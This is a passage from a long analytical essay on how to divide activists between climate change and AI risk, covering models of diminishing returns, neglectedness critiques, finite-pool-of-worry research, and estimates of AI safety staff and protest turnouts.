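With weights of 10 and 1, the right numbers of activists are 1,000 and 100 if v is 0.01. If these people would otherwise do twice as much good, say as nurses, the right numbers fall to 500 and 50. If they would do half as much, the numbers rise to 2,000 and 200, but the ratio is ten to one in every case.

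Climate change can therefore have too many activists compared with AI even if both have too few. Chatonsky can consistently think that the climate effort is insufficient and that the AI effort is far smaller still. The survey respondent who wanted resources moved from AI to climate change must also assume that the extra people can't come from anywhere else.

The value of what people would otherwise be doing also differs between kinds of activist. Someone who marches on a free Saturday gives up little, while someone who leaves a hospital job to become a paid organiser may give up a lot. Even if both did equal good per hour of activism, the right number of hours would be higher for marchers than for paid organisers.

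### Why returns might be logarithmic

In *Areas of endeavour*, an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should be roughly logarithmic in any area that contains many different problems. He was thinking mainly of research fields, but he also mentions lobbying for a range of related policy changes, which is closer to activism.

He assumes that the difficulty of the problems varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude. If a movement has ten possible wins that would each take about 10 people, it also has about ten that would each take 100 and ten that would each take 1,000. He also assumes that harder wins are not systematically more valuable than easier ones, and that no single win is worth far more than the rest. The easy group then takes 100 people in all, the middle group 1,000 and the hard group 10,000, while each group does about the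 same amount of good. Every tenfold increase in people therefore brings the same benefit as the last one, and every doubling brings the same benefit as the last doubling.

This reasoning assumes that people take on the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt finds a similar pattern if they choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost, at least across the middle of the range. He also modelled people who know nothing about the problems and work equally on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 divided the value of the next unit by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would divide it by 2. With 200 such problems, the value was divided by 1.9. These results correspond to an η of about 0.5 and 0.9. He suspects that they differ from logarithmic returns because people in the model run out of problems, while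 real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

A different argument applies to a movement with only one goal, such as a treaty. Suppose nobody knows whether winning it will take 1,000 activists, 10,000, 100,000 or a million, and all four seem equally likely. Each tenfold increase then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the campaign will either reach the required size and win or fall short and achieve nothing.

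There is some evidence for the pattern in science. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have shown a similar trend. But Cotton-Barratt also reports a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number, and found logarithmic growth in mature fields and square-root growth in young ones. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure, though, that counting contributors is a good way to measure progress.

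Square-root growth is the η = 0.5 case, where a tenfold difference in weight justifies a hundredfold difference in people. The campaign against AI risk is much younger than the climate movement. If its returns grow with the square root of the number of activists while the climate movement's grow logarithmically, no fixed ratio is right, and AI's share of activists should grow as the total grows. This is speculative, because Wagner-Döbler studied scientists, and a young protest movement may not behave like a young branch of physics.

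In campaigning, the assumption about value is probably the weakest. A binding treaty is harder to win than a company's voluntary promise, but it is also worth more. If harder wins are typically worth more, returns diminish more slowly than Cotton-Barratt's law predicts, and the larger risk deserves more than its proportional share.

### Whether tractability can cancel a large difference in size

People who concede that one risk is much larger sometimes reply that nobody can do much about it. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, argues that differences in tractability can offset only a limited difference in size. His baseline is a problem where doubling the resources would solve 10%. For a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling would solve 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks most solvable problems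 are easier than that. He expects, for instance, that a thousand times the current effort would give much better than a 10% chance of founding a colony on Mars. At the other end, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is a hundred times that from climate change. Someone who accepts his figures but wants equal numbers of activists for each would have to make the strong claim that climate change belongs at the very top of Kwa's range and AI at the very bottom. People who reject Ord's ratio could want equal numbers without making that claim.

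Kwa allows for exceptions, such as when a problem is impossible to solve or people have no plan of attack, which is why physicists do not work on teleportation. Some problems also have constant returns. For example, each load of rubbish cleared from a garden takes about the same effort from start to finish. One commenter on Kwa's post suggested that AI might be a case with no plan of attack, and cited a statement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising angle on the core problem. That statement was about making superintelligence safe. The protesters who want companies to pause have a plan that may or may not succeed, but it doesn't require solving the technical problem first.

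Another commenter thought that the argument fails for problems that hardly anybody works on. The commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations to fund. People could eventually start some, but doubling the effort on heat adaptation was close to meaningless for a donor with money to spend that year.

### Objections to neglectedness

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' framework, objects to counting it against a cause that many people already work on it. 80,000 Hours had listed US government spending on climate change, roughly $8 billion a year, among its main arguments against working on the problem. The essay argues that an entrepreneur would hardly take a large inflow of money into a market as a reason to stay out.

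Several of the essay's objections apply directly to activists:

- Campaigners can work against each other. Some climate activists promote nuclear power and others oppose it. If their efforts cancelled out completely, the framework would still count all of them as people already working on climate change, so the cause would look less neglected though nobody had achieved anything.
- Returns should diminish more slowly on big problems, which have more easy tasks to get through. The same number of people can therefore mean that one problem is crowded while another has barely started.
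- A few unusual people often do much of the good. What a person is suited to may matter more than how many others are already there.
- If nobody works on a problem, one more person is an infinite percentage increase, and the formula breaks down.

Two people from 80,000 Hours replied in the comments. One pointed out that the framework already includes personal fit, which can change a cause's value for a given person by up to a hundredfold. The other agreed that such considerations narrow the gap between AI and climate change but did not think they reversed it. He or she added that 80,000 Hours' overall judgment already allowed for them.

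The essay's author also complains that the formula is true by definition, because the percentages cancel and any other quantity could take their place. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a short draft from October 2025, replies that many critics attack the informal version of the framework, in which people treat the three factors as loosely defined merits, rather than the formal one. This reply is fair but limited. The multiplication is irrefutable, but we need a theory of returns to decide how many people each risk should get, and most of the objections are about that theory. For example, when two climate groups cancel each other out, the remedy is to leave both out of x.

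A cause may also have few people because others have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. If all activists were well informed and wanted the same things, they would already have moved to wherever they could do the most good, and a newcomer could learn nothing from a small headcount. As far as anyone can tell, activists don't choose causes that way. Still, the objection deserves some weight for causes that experts have examined and abandoned.

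One of the 80,000 Hours commenters suggested estimating a cause's effective resources by multiplying the square root of its funding by the square root of its talent. Quadrupling the funding would then double both the cause's effective resources and the amount that one more person adds to them. If returns to those resources are logarithmic, each added unit is worth half as much, so the two effects cancel. Under these assumptions, the hundreds of billions of dollars that Chatonsky lists for climate change don't by themselves make another climate activist less useful.

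### Thresholds and increasing returns

Many campaigns probably achieve almost nothing while they are very small, but the allocation rule assumes that the first person to join does the most good. In *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008) studied projects whose benefits follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Vaccination is their clearest example. The first few vaccinations in a town do little to stop an epidemic, later ones protect the whole population, and the last ones add little. They also mention advertising, where a small campaign has no noticeable effect on a country.

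They show that when the budget is small enough, all of it should go to one project. In one of their examples, two identical projects each have this benefit:

b(x) = x² / (x² + 2(1 − x)²)

Let x = 1 stand for 1,000 activists and b for the chance that a campaign succeeds. If 800 activists all join one campaign, it has an 89% chance of success. If they split evenly between two campaigns, each has an 18% chance. The earlier rule gives equal numbers to equal risks whatever η is, so here it would more than halve the expected number of successes.

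With any total up to 1,000 activists, everyone should join the same campaign. Between 1,000 and 1,225, the best split is unequal, and people should move from the bigger campaign to the smaller one as the total grows. Above 1,225, an equal split is best. With 1,300 activists, for example, each campaign gets 650 and has a 63% chance of success.

*Against neglectedness* describes an extreme version, in which a project yields almost nothing until somebody completes the last step. Its examples include eradicating a disease and getting safe AI exactly right. If the amount of work needed is fixed, each hour contributes equally to the result, and diminishing returns hardly matter.

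A threshold undermines the rule only when people have some idea where it is. If it could be anywhere between a thousand people and a million, returns are still logarithmic in expectation, as with the treaty. Commenting on Kwa's post, Cotton-Barratt described logarithmic returns as what to assume in ignorance, and gave the COVID vaccine as a case where people knew more. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made an appreciable difference, but going from $1 million to $2 million could not, because nobody could distribute a vaccine to billions of people for that sum. If protest movements have a known threshold, which is an empirical question, a small movement divided between two causes might achieve less than one that concentrated on either.

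### Catastrophes that interact

The rule also treats each risk separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can give the wrong answer when preventing a catastrophe takes a large part of a society's income. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each will halve what people can consume. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and at that date. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor.

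| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting either of the two catastrophes would cost 35% of consumption, and people would be willing to pay up to 40%. Society still does best by averting only one, because after paying 35% once it can less easily afford to pay again. An economist who examined each catastrophe separately would miss this and recommend averting both.

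The largest catastrophe isn't always the one to avert first, either. In another example, society faces three catastrophes. Averting the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting each of the others is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth of it. If doing nothing scores 1 and higher is better, averting only the first scores 1.33, averting all three scores 1.37, and averting only the second and third scores 1.41.

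Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real threats, from a "mega-virus" to earthquakes. On these figures, a moderately risk-averse society should avert five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. A strongly risk-averse society should avert the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They stress how speculative the inputs are, and the list omits AI, so we can learn very little about climate change itself from the result. But it does show that the right priorities can change with people's attitude to risk, even if the estimates of harm don't change.

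This matters more for deciding what activists should demand than for dividing them between risks. A few thousand more campaigners would cost the world economy almost nothing, while rebuilding the energy system or forgoing the profits of advanced AI would cost far more. A person could reasonably give equal time to the climate and AI campaigns and still doubt that a government should meet both sets of demands in full.

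One risk also changes the value of reducing another. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% if another were coming too, because they would be poorer and need the money more. A risk of extinction has the opposite effect. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone before 2050, then preventing climate deaths after 2050 is worth about 10% less, because there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody would have been alive to save. This correction is small, since estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than 10%.

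### Risks that fall due at different times

A movement can reassign people between risks over the years, but the rule treats the split as a single decision. Suppose 1,100 people will each work for 40 years, for a total of 44,000 years of work, and returns are logarithmic in the total work done on each risk. One risk will either strike or pass within 10 years. The other is ten times larger but would not strike until after 40 years. The best split is still ten to one, with 40,000 years of work on the larger risk and 4,000 on the smaller.

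All 4,000 of those years of work have to come in the first decade, so 400 of the 1,100 people should work on the nearer and smaller risk for ten years, and afterwards everyone should work on the larger one. A constant split of 1,000 to 100 would give the nearer risk only 1,000 years of work in that decade. If the two risks were equally large, everyone should start with the nearer one, though an outsider who counted the people working on each risk in the first year would call that wildly disproportionate.

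People who expect an AI catastrophe within a decade can use this argument to ask for far more than a proportional share of activists now. But nobody knows the date, and if the danger from AI persists for 40 years, the case for front-loading mostly disappears. The example also assumes that climate work in the 2060s is worth as much as climate work today. In Bressler's model, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 still causes deaths in the 2090s, so a yearly cut in emissions prevents more deaths if it is made earlier. That moves the best split for the first decade back towards climate change, though how far depends on what activists can do about emissions in those years.

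Martin and Pindyck found that which catastrophes were worth averting also depended on the rate at which people discount the future, and that averting all seven was best only when both the discount rate and risk aversion were low. Discounting favours nearer risks, separately from any effect of the time left to work on them.

A cause that is neglected today may also not stay neglected. Cotton-Barratt notes that if people don't do a piece of research now, others will probably do it later, so the main benefit of doing it now is getting the result sooner. Likewise, if thousands of people will join the AI protests next year anyway, someone who joins today mainly brings the campaign forward by a few months. Those months matter a great deal if a decision about AI falls within them, and perhaps very little otherwise.

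## Checking whether concern for one risk takes from another

The split of 1,100 people between two risks assumed a fixed total, as many complaints about proportion do. That assumption needs to be tested separately for worry, attention, money and activists' time. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about AI can't spend those minutes reading about floods, but may well end the day more worried about both.

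### The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that worrying more about one threat lowers worry about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who described the effect in 1991. Weber (2006) applied it to climate change, warning that if scientists described global warming more vividly to frighten people into acting, people might become less concerned about other dangers.

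Her main evidence is an experiment that Hansen and colleagues ran with Argentine farmers. The farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios, the second of which included a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. In both, they rated their worry about the weather and climate, national politics, and prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

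A scale from 0 to 10 doesn't force people to trade one worry against another, so the fall is evidence for the hypothesis. But the forecast came in the second scenario, and some of the worry about politics may have faded because the farmers were answering the same questions again. Weber also mentions that Americans seemed to become less concerned about the environment after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Researchers were later able to test the hypothesis on a much larger scale because of COVID-19.

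### Climate concern during COVID-19

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) treated the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment, a sudden change outside the researchers' control whose effects they could observe. They tested the finite pool of worry alongside a second hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, which holds that attending more to one threat lowers attention to others, regardless of whether worry changes. They asked people in the United States, Italy and China how much they attended to and worried about various threats, and tracked Twitter and the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

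*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier poster on the project by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), reports data from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. On Twitter and in the news, more attention to COVID-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism, but more to unemployment and the economy. A new threat may therefore take attention mainly from threats that seem unrelated to it, while increasing attention to those that seem connected.

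Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) found much the same in Britain. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, they surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. However, the share of British tweets that included the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began.

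A third of the people in the first survey did not answer the second. Between the two surveys there were also huge climate protests and severe wildfires in Australia, which might have raised concern and hidden a fall caused by COVID-19. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because people who had heard about the protests or the fires did not change their views more than people who hadn't.

*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) counted the links that people in the United States shared on Facebook. Climate links fell from 0.25% of the daily total to 0.05% in spring 2020. The absolute number of climate links also fell, so the smaller share wasn't simply the result of people sharing more of everything else. The number recovered that autumn, during record wildfires, and then dropped again. Attention to climate change can evidently recover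 within months, but it may take a disaster for that to happen.

### Measuring emotion in tweets

The strongest evidence that worry itself fell comes from Twitter. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022) reports that when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) covers nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, scored with three lexicons (lists of words matched to emotions). Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions declined when COVID-19 surged, even after the researchers accounted for hurricanes, wildfires, media coverage and the 2020 election. The link between COVID-19 surges and these declines weakened in 2021 and again in 2022.

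A survey covers everyone in a sample, including people who never post, while a lexicon measures only the words people post. With a lexicon, a loss of attention can therefore look like a loss of worry. Suppose 100 people tweet about climate change each week, 60 of them in frightened language. If 30 of those 60 start tweeting about the virus instead, the share of frightened climate tweets falls from 60% to 43%, though nobody has become less worried about the climate.

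The choice of lexicon matters too. Van Eck compared climate blogs with climate tweets and got different results from different tools for classifying emotion. The 2025 study used three lexicons, which partly guards against this but can't correct for people who have stopped tweeting.

Surveys have the opposite weakness. Spisak and colleagues point out that people may claim to be concerned about climate change because it sounds good, but do very little about it. The questions can also influence the answers. For *Credible Threat* (2020), Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues randomly gave 3,203 Americans a short survey about either climate change or the coronavirus in April 2020. At the end, about 800 of them chose which of six policies they supported, three for each risk. People were more likely to support policies on the risk they had just answered nine questions about. But people who supported action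 on one risk were also more likely to support action on the other. Both patterns can hold if some people want governments to do more about every threat, while each person leans towards whichever threat is on their mind.

People seem to keep worrying about the climate even during a war. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. There is no survey of the same people from before the war, and anxious people might give high answers to both questions. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite evidence on the other side. Concern about climate change seems to have fallen in Britain and the United States during the recession after the 2008 financial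 crisis, and in an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, Europeans supported climate policies less when the researchers mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression.

Overall, people do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. A pandemic did not reduce worry about the climate, although a recession may. The case that attention is limited is much stronger. A climate campaigner is therefore probably wrong to complain that news about AI has made people stop caring about the climate, but could be right that it has made them stop talking about it.

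### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present AI harms

People who work on the harms AI does now have made a similar complaint. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price disputes the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In Noema magazine, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers wrote that they expected talk of extinction to draw attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics too, because attention is finite and people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

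Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for each topic. Everyone then rated the harms and benefits of AI. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was, and how large its impact would be.

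The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms did not consistently fall. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes chance findings likely, and after they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment. It was probably a fluke, but reading about extinction could still have a small effect on how serious present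 harms seem.

The experiments measured people's opinions just after they read five headlines, so they don't show what months of coverage would do. Participants could give every harm a high rating, so they never had to choose between them. The experiments also didn't measure how legislators spend their time or where foundations send their money, which was Buolamwini's complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the complaint "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of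 alertness to present ones.

### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Some evidence comes from government action in 2023, when the risk of human extinction from AI first got wide coverage. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Members of the US Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. By contrast, at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, while one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

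Grants to groups working on present harms also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The Distributed AI Research Institute received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

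A researcher in AI governance, who leans towards the side worried about extinction, compared Google searches about extinction with searches about present harms from January 2022 onwards. For most topics and people connected with present harms, the estimated effect of interest in extinction was too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in extinction rose, interest in copyright seemed to fall somewhat, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise. These estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and the researcher concedes that something probably did.

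These records make it unlikely that talk of extinction caused a collapse in support for work on present harms. But they don't rule out a smaller loss, since funders might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so a change in their priorities in mid-2023 might not have shown up by the end of the year. The 2023 coverage was also brief, and the much heavier coverage in autumn 2026 could have a different effect.

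None of this evidence directly tests whether concern about AI takes attention from climate change. Extinction and bias are both problems with AI, so an article about one may lead a reader to the other, much as COVID-19 brought attention to unemployment. Climate change has less to do with AI, so news about AI may draw attention away from it, as news about COVID-19 did. If so, Richards and his co-authors had a better case than the critics who defended work on present harms.

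### Front pages, parliamentary time and activists' hours

Front pages have limited space, and parliaments have limited time for debate. Spisak and colleagues cite Jian-Hua Zhu, who proposed in 1992 that issues compete for the public agenda in a zero-sum way.

Even then, the loss doesn't have to fall on the rival cause. In Evensen and colleagues' data, "covid" appeared in 1.5% of British tweets from March to August 2020, while the share containing "climate" fell by 0.08 percentage points. Even if every lost climate tweet had gone to COVID-19, about 95% of COVID-19's share must have come from other subjects. The loss was still severe for climate campaigners, because it was more than half of climate's earlier share. A smaller surge of interest in AI would presumably take less attention from climate, though nobody can say how much without knowing which stories editors drop to make room for it.

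Parliamentary time is harder to judge. A member of Congress can introduce a bill with little effort, so the bills of 2023 are weak evidence of whether AI's present harms got a fair share of debate. How much legislators get done in their fixed hours also varies, partly because a single measure can address several harms, as Biden's order did.

Organisations make similar choices about their staff. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its active effort on helping people work on the transition to highly capable AI, while keeping its existing material on other problems online. Staff who might have written new material about climate change or pandemics now work on AI instead, so in this case the focus on one cause did take staff time from others.

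An activist's hours are limited in the same way, at least for someone who already campaigns as much as they can. Someone with free evenings could join a second campaign without leaving the first, but might not want to. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people who worry about a risk take one step against it and then stop, presumably because that step relieves the worry. Argentine farmers who could store grain, for example, were less likely to irrigate or sign up for crop insurance. A person who has marched for the climate might likewise feel they have done their part. This is a guess, though, because Weber's examples involve several steps against the same risk, whereas climate change and AI are separate risks.

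At least one prominent climate activist has taken up AI. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, helped set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI should be developed. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the march that Pull the Plug organised in London in February 2026 with PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI. About 300 people were there at its peak. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners did not have to choose between AI's present harms and its possible future ones. She was not talking about climate change, and she may well still campaign on it.

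One founder's new project doesn't show that ordinary climate activists are following her. Even if everyone on the march had come from the climate movement, the movement would have lost only a tiny share of its activists, since 3% of Evensen and colleagues' British sample said that they or a relative had taken part in Extinction Rebellion's protests. Many marchers also named data centres and their water use among their reasons for coming, and Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march. An hour spent opposing a data centre can count towards both causes, so even activists don't always have to divide their time between them.

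## Counting activists and what a count can show

Movements that share activists are hard to count separately. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the form for a London march on 5 December 2026, lets people choose a bloc, such as climate, trade union or student. Newspapers will count everyone in the climate bloc towards the turnout for AI, although some of those marchers may spend the rest of the year campaigning on climate change.

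A headcount for a cause can cover paid staff, members, marchers, donors or signatories, who differ enormously in how much they do. Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, gives several counts for the group he directs. About 20 volunteers spend more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 fairly reliably turn up when he asks them. Its February march in London with Pull the Plug drew around 300. The group's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year.

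To compare these people with paid staff, one can convert their hours into full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the amount of work one full-time employee does. Twenty volunteers who each give three hours a month do 60 hours of work a month, which is less than half of one FTE. Three hundred people who march for four hours put in 1,200 hours, about what one full-time employee works in seven or eight months. Some people may contribute little or no time, such as a donor who only gives money or a signatory who spends a minute signing.

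### Staff, marchers and signatories on AI

The most detailed count of paid work on AI safety dates from September 2025. A researcher listed 70 technical organisations and 45 that work on policy, governance and advocacy. He found them with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) each had. Leaving out groups that had closed, he counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

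Several readers thought the total was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, estimated that his centre had 18 technical FTEs, while the list gave it 10. He also pointed out that the list omitted many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without using the label. Other errors make the total too high. The list gives 25 FTEs to a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant, and it includes Apart Research twice. The researcher agreed that he had really counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out many people who do the work elsewhere.

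The count is also out of date. Another estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, though the field may not have jobs for most of them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (March 2026) suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, so she was presumably counting more narrowly.

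Most of the 1,100 do research or advise governments, and few are activists. The researcher labelled nine of the organisations he counted as advocacy groups, and these had 79 FTEs in total, including 20 at PauseAI. Citing 1,100 as the number of AI activists therefore overstates the number of paid activists more than tenfold and leaves out nearly everyone who marches.

The biggest AI marches have been in London. PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people joined the one in February, and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. On 21 November, PauseAI's British branch led another march, from the BBC to Downing Street. The Turkish outlet Anews reported hundreds of marchers. *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*, a report on the Russian news site Подмосковье сегодня, cited an estimate of about 1,000 from a correspondent for the state news agency TASS.

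A group called Stop the AI Race has organised smaller protests in San Francisco. Reported turnout was dozens of people in March (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*), over 200 in July (Hindustan Times, *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*), and about two dozen in September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

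Many more people, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want to be able to slow down later if AI systems begin to speed up their own development faster than people can understand or control. As The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* makes clear, they are not asking anybody to slow down now.

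On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Of the signatories, 70 left a comment. By the next day Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, and by early August Willison put the number at 1,324. Whether these people are activists is debatable. Signing is a form of public campaigning, but someone who signs once and goes back to training models has done less campaigning than someone who marched round King's Cross for an afternoon in February.

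### Measuring the size of a march

Reports of the February march in London differ by more than a factor of ten. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) reports 100 activists at the opening rally of what seems to have been the same march. Transformer reported a peak of 300, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer remembered marching with "thousands of other people".

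Most of these numbers can be true at once; only the claim of "thousands" is hard to believe. Some people arrived after the opening rally, and the organisers' total includes everyone who came at any point, including to the discussion afterwards. If 300 people were there at the peak, another 200 could have left earlier or arrived later. Miller calls the figure of 300 "highly uncertain", because people were moving and no one could see the whole march at once.

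Multiplying the area a standing crowd fills by its density gives an estimate of its size. Herbert Jacobs, a journalism professor at Berkeley, popularised this method in the 1960s after studying photographs of student protests. His rules of thumb were about one person per square metre for a loose crowd, a little over two for a dense crowd, and about four for a packed crowd.

People need more room to walk than to stand, so a march is usually less dense than a standing crowd. Suppose a march fills 100 metres of a road that is 10 metres wide, or 1,000 square metres. At 0.3 people per square metre there are 300 marchers, and at 0.5 there are 500. Few observers standing on the pavement could tell these densities apart. It may be better to count marchers as they pass one spot. If 30 people pass each minute and the march takes ten minutes to go by, the count is 300. This misses anyone who left before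 reaching that spot or joined after it.

The Metropolitan Police told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that they combine estimates of density with footage from drones, helicopters and street cameras. They used these methods to estimate that around 60,000 people joined a nationalist march in London in May 2026, while one of its organisers, Tommy Robinson, claimed "millions". Milad Haghani, an expert on crowds, told Full Fact that a million people would pack 40 Westminster Bridges from end to end. The bridge is about 250 metres long and 26 wide, so he was assuming nearly four people per square metre, which is too dense for anyone to march.

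Organisers of other causes also make large claims. Dnews' *Λονδίνο* reports that the organisers of a London demonstration against the far right that March announced half a million people, while the police first estimated just over 50,000. The dispute over whether 300 or 500 people joined the AI march is minor by comparison.

But errors of this size make it hard to see trends. Miller says that attendance at PauseAI's British protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February, that rate predicts about 710 in November, which is consistent with a report of "hundreds" and not far from one of 1,000. One of his readers objected that about half of the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug. Over two and a half years, the reader counted 20, 20, 40 and then 150 people who had come to demand a pause. Those numbers double about every ten months on average, with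 most of the growth at the last march. Miller thought 150 was a little low but otherwise accepted the criticism.

### How the category changes the ratio

A week before the November march in London, climate campaigners marched in Antalya, the Turkish city hosting the UN climate summit. Bianet's *Peoples' Climate Summit opens with global climate march in Antalya* (2026) put turnout at about 5,000. The Straits Times' *Thousands rally against COP31 as climate talks hit midpoint* (2026) gave a police estimate of over 7,000, and UA.News' *Around 10,000 people protested in Antalya during COP31* reported the organisers' figure.

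The ratio between that march and the London one in February depends heavily on which crowd figures you use. Ten thousand climate marchers against 300 for AI is 33 to one, but 5,000 against 500 is ten to one. Using the same kind of source for both is fairer, and the organisers' figures, 10,000 and 500, give 20 to one.

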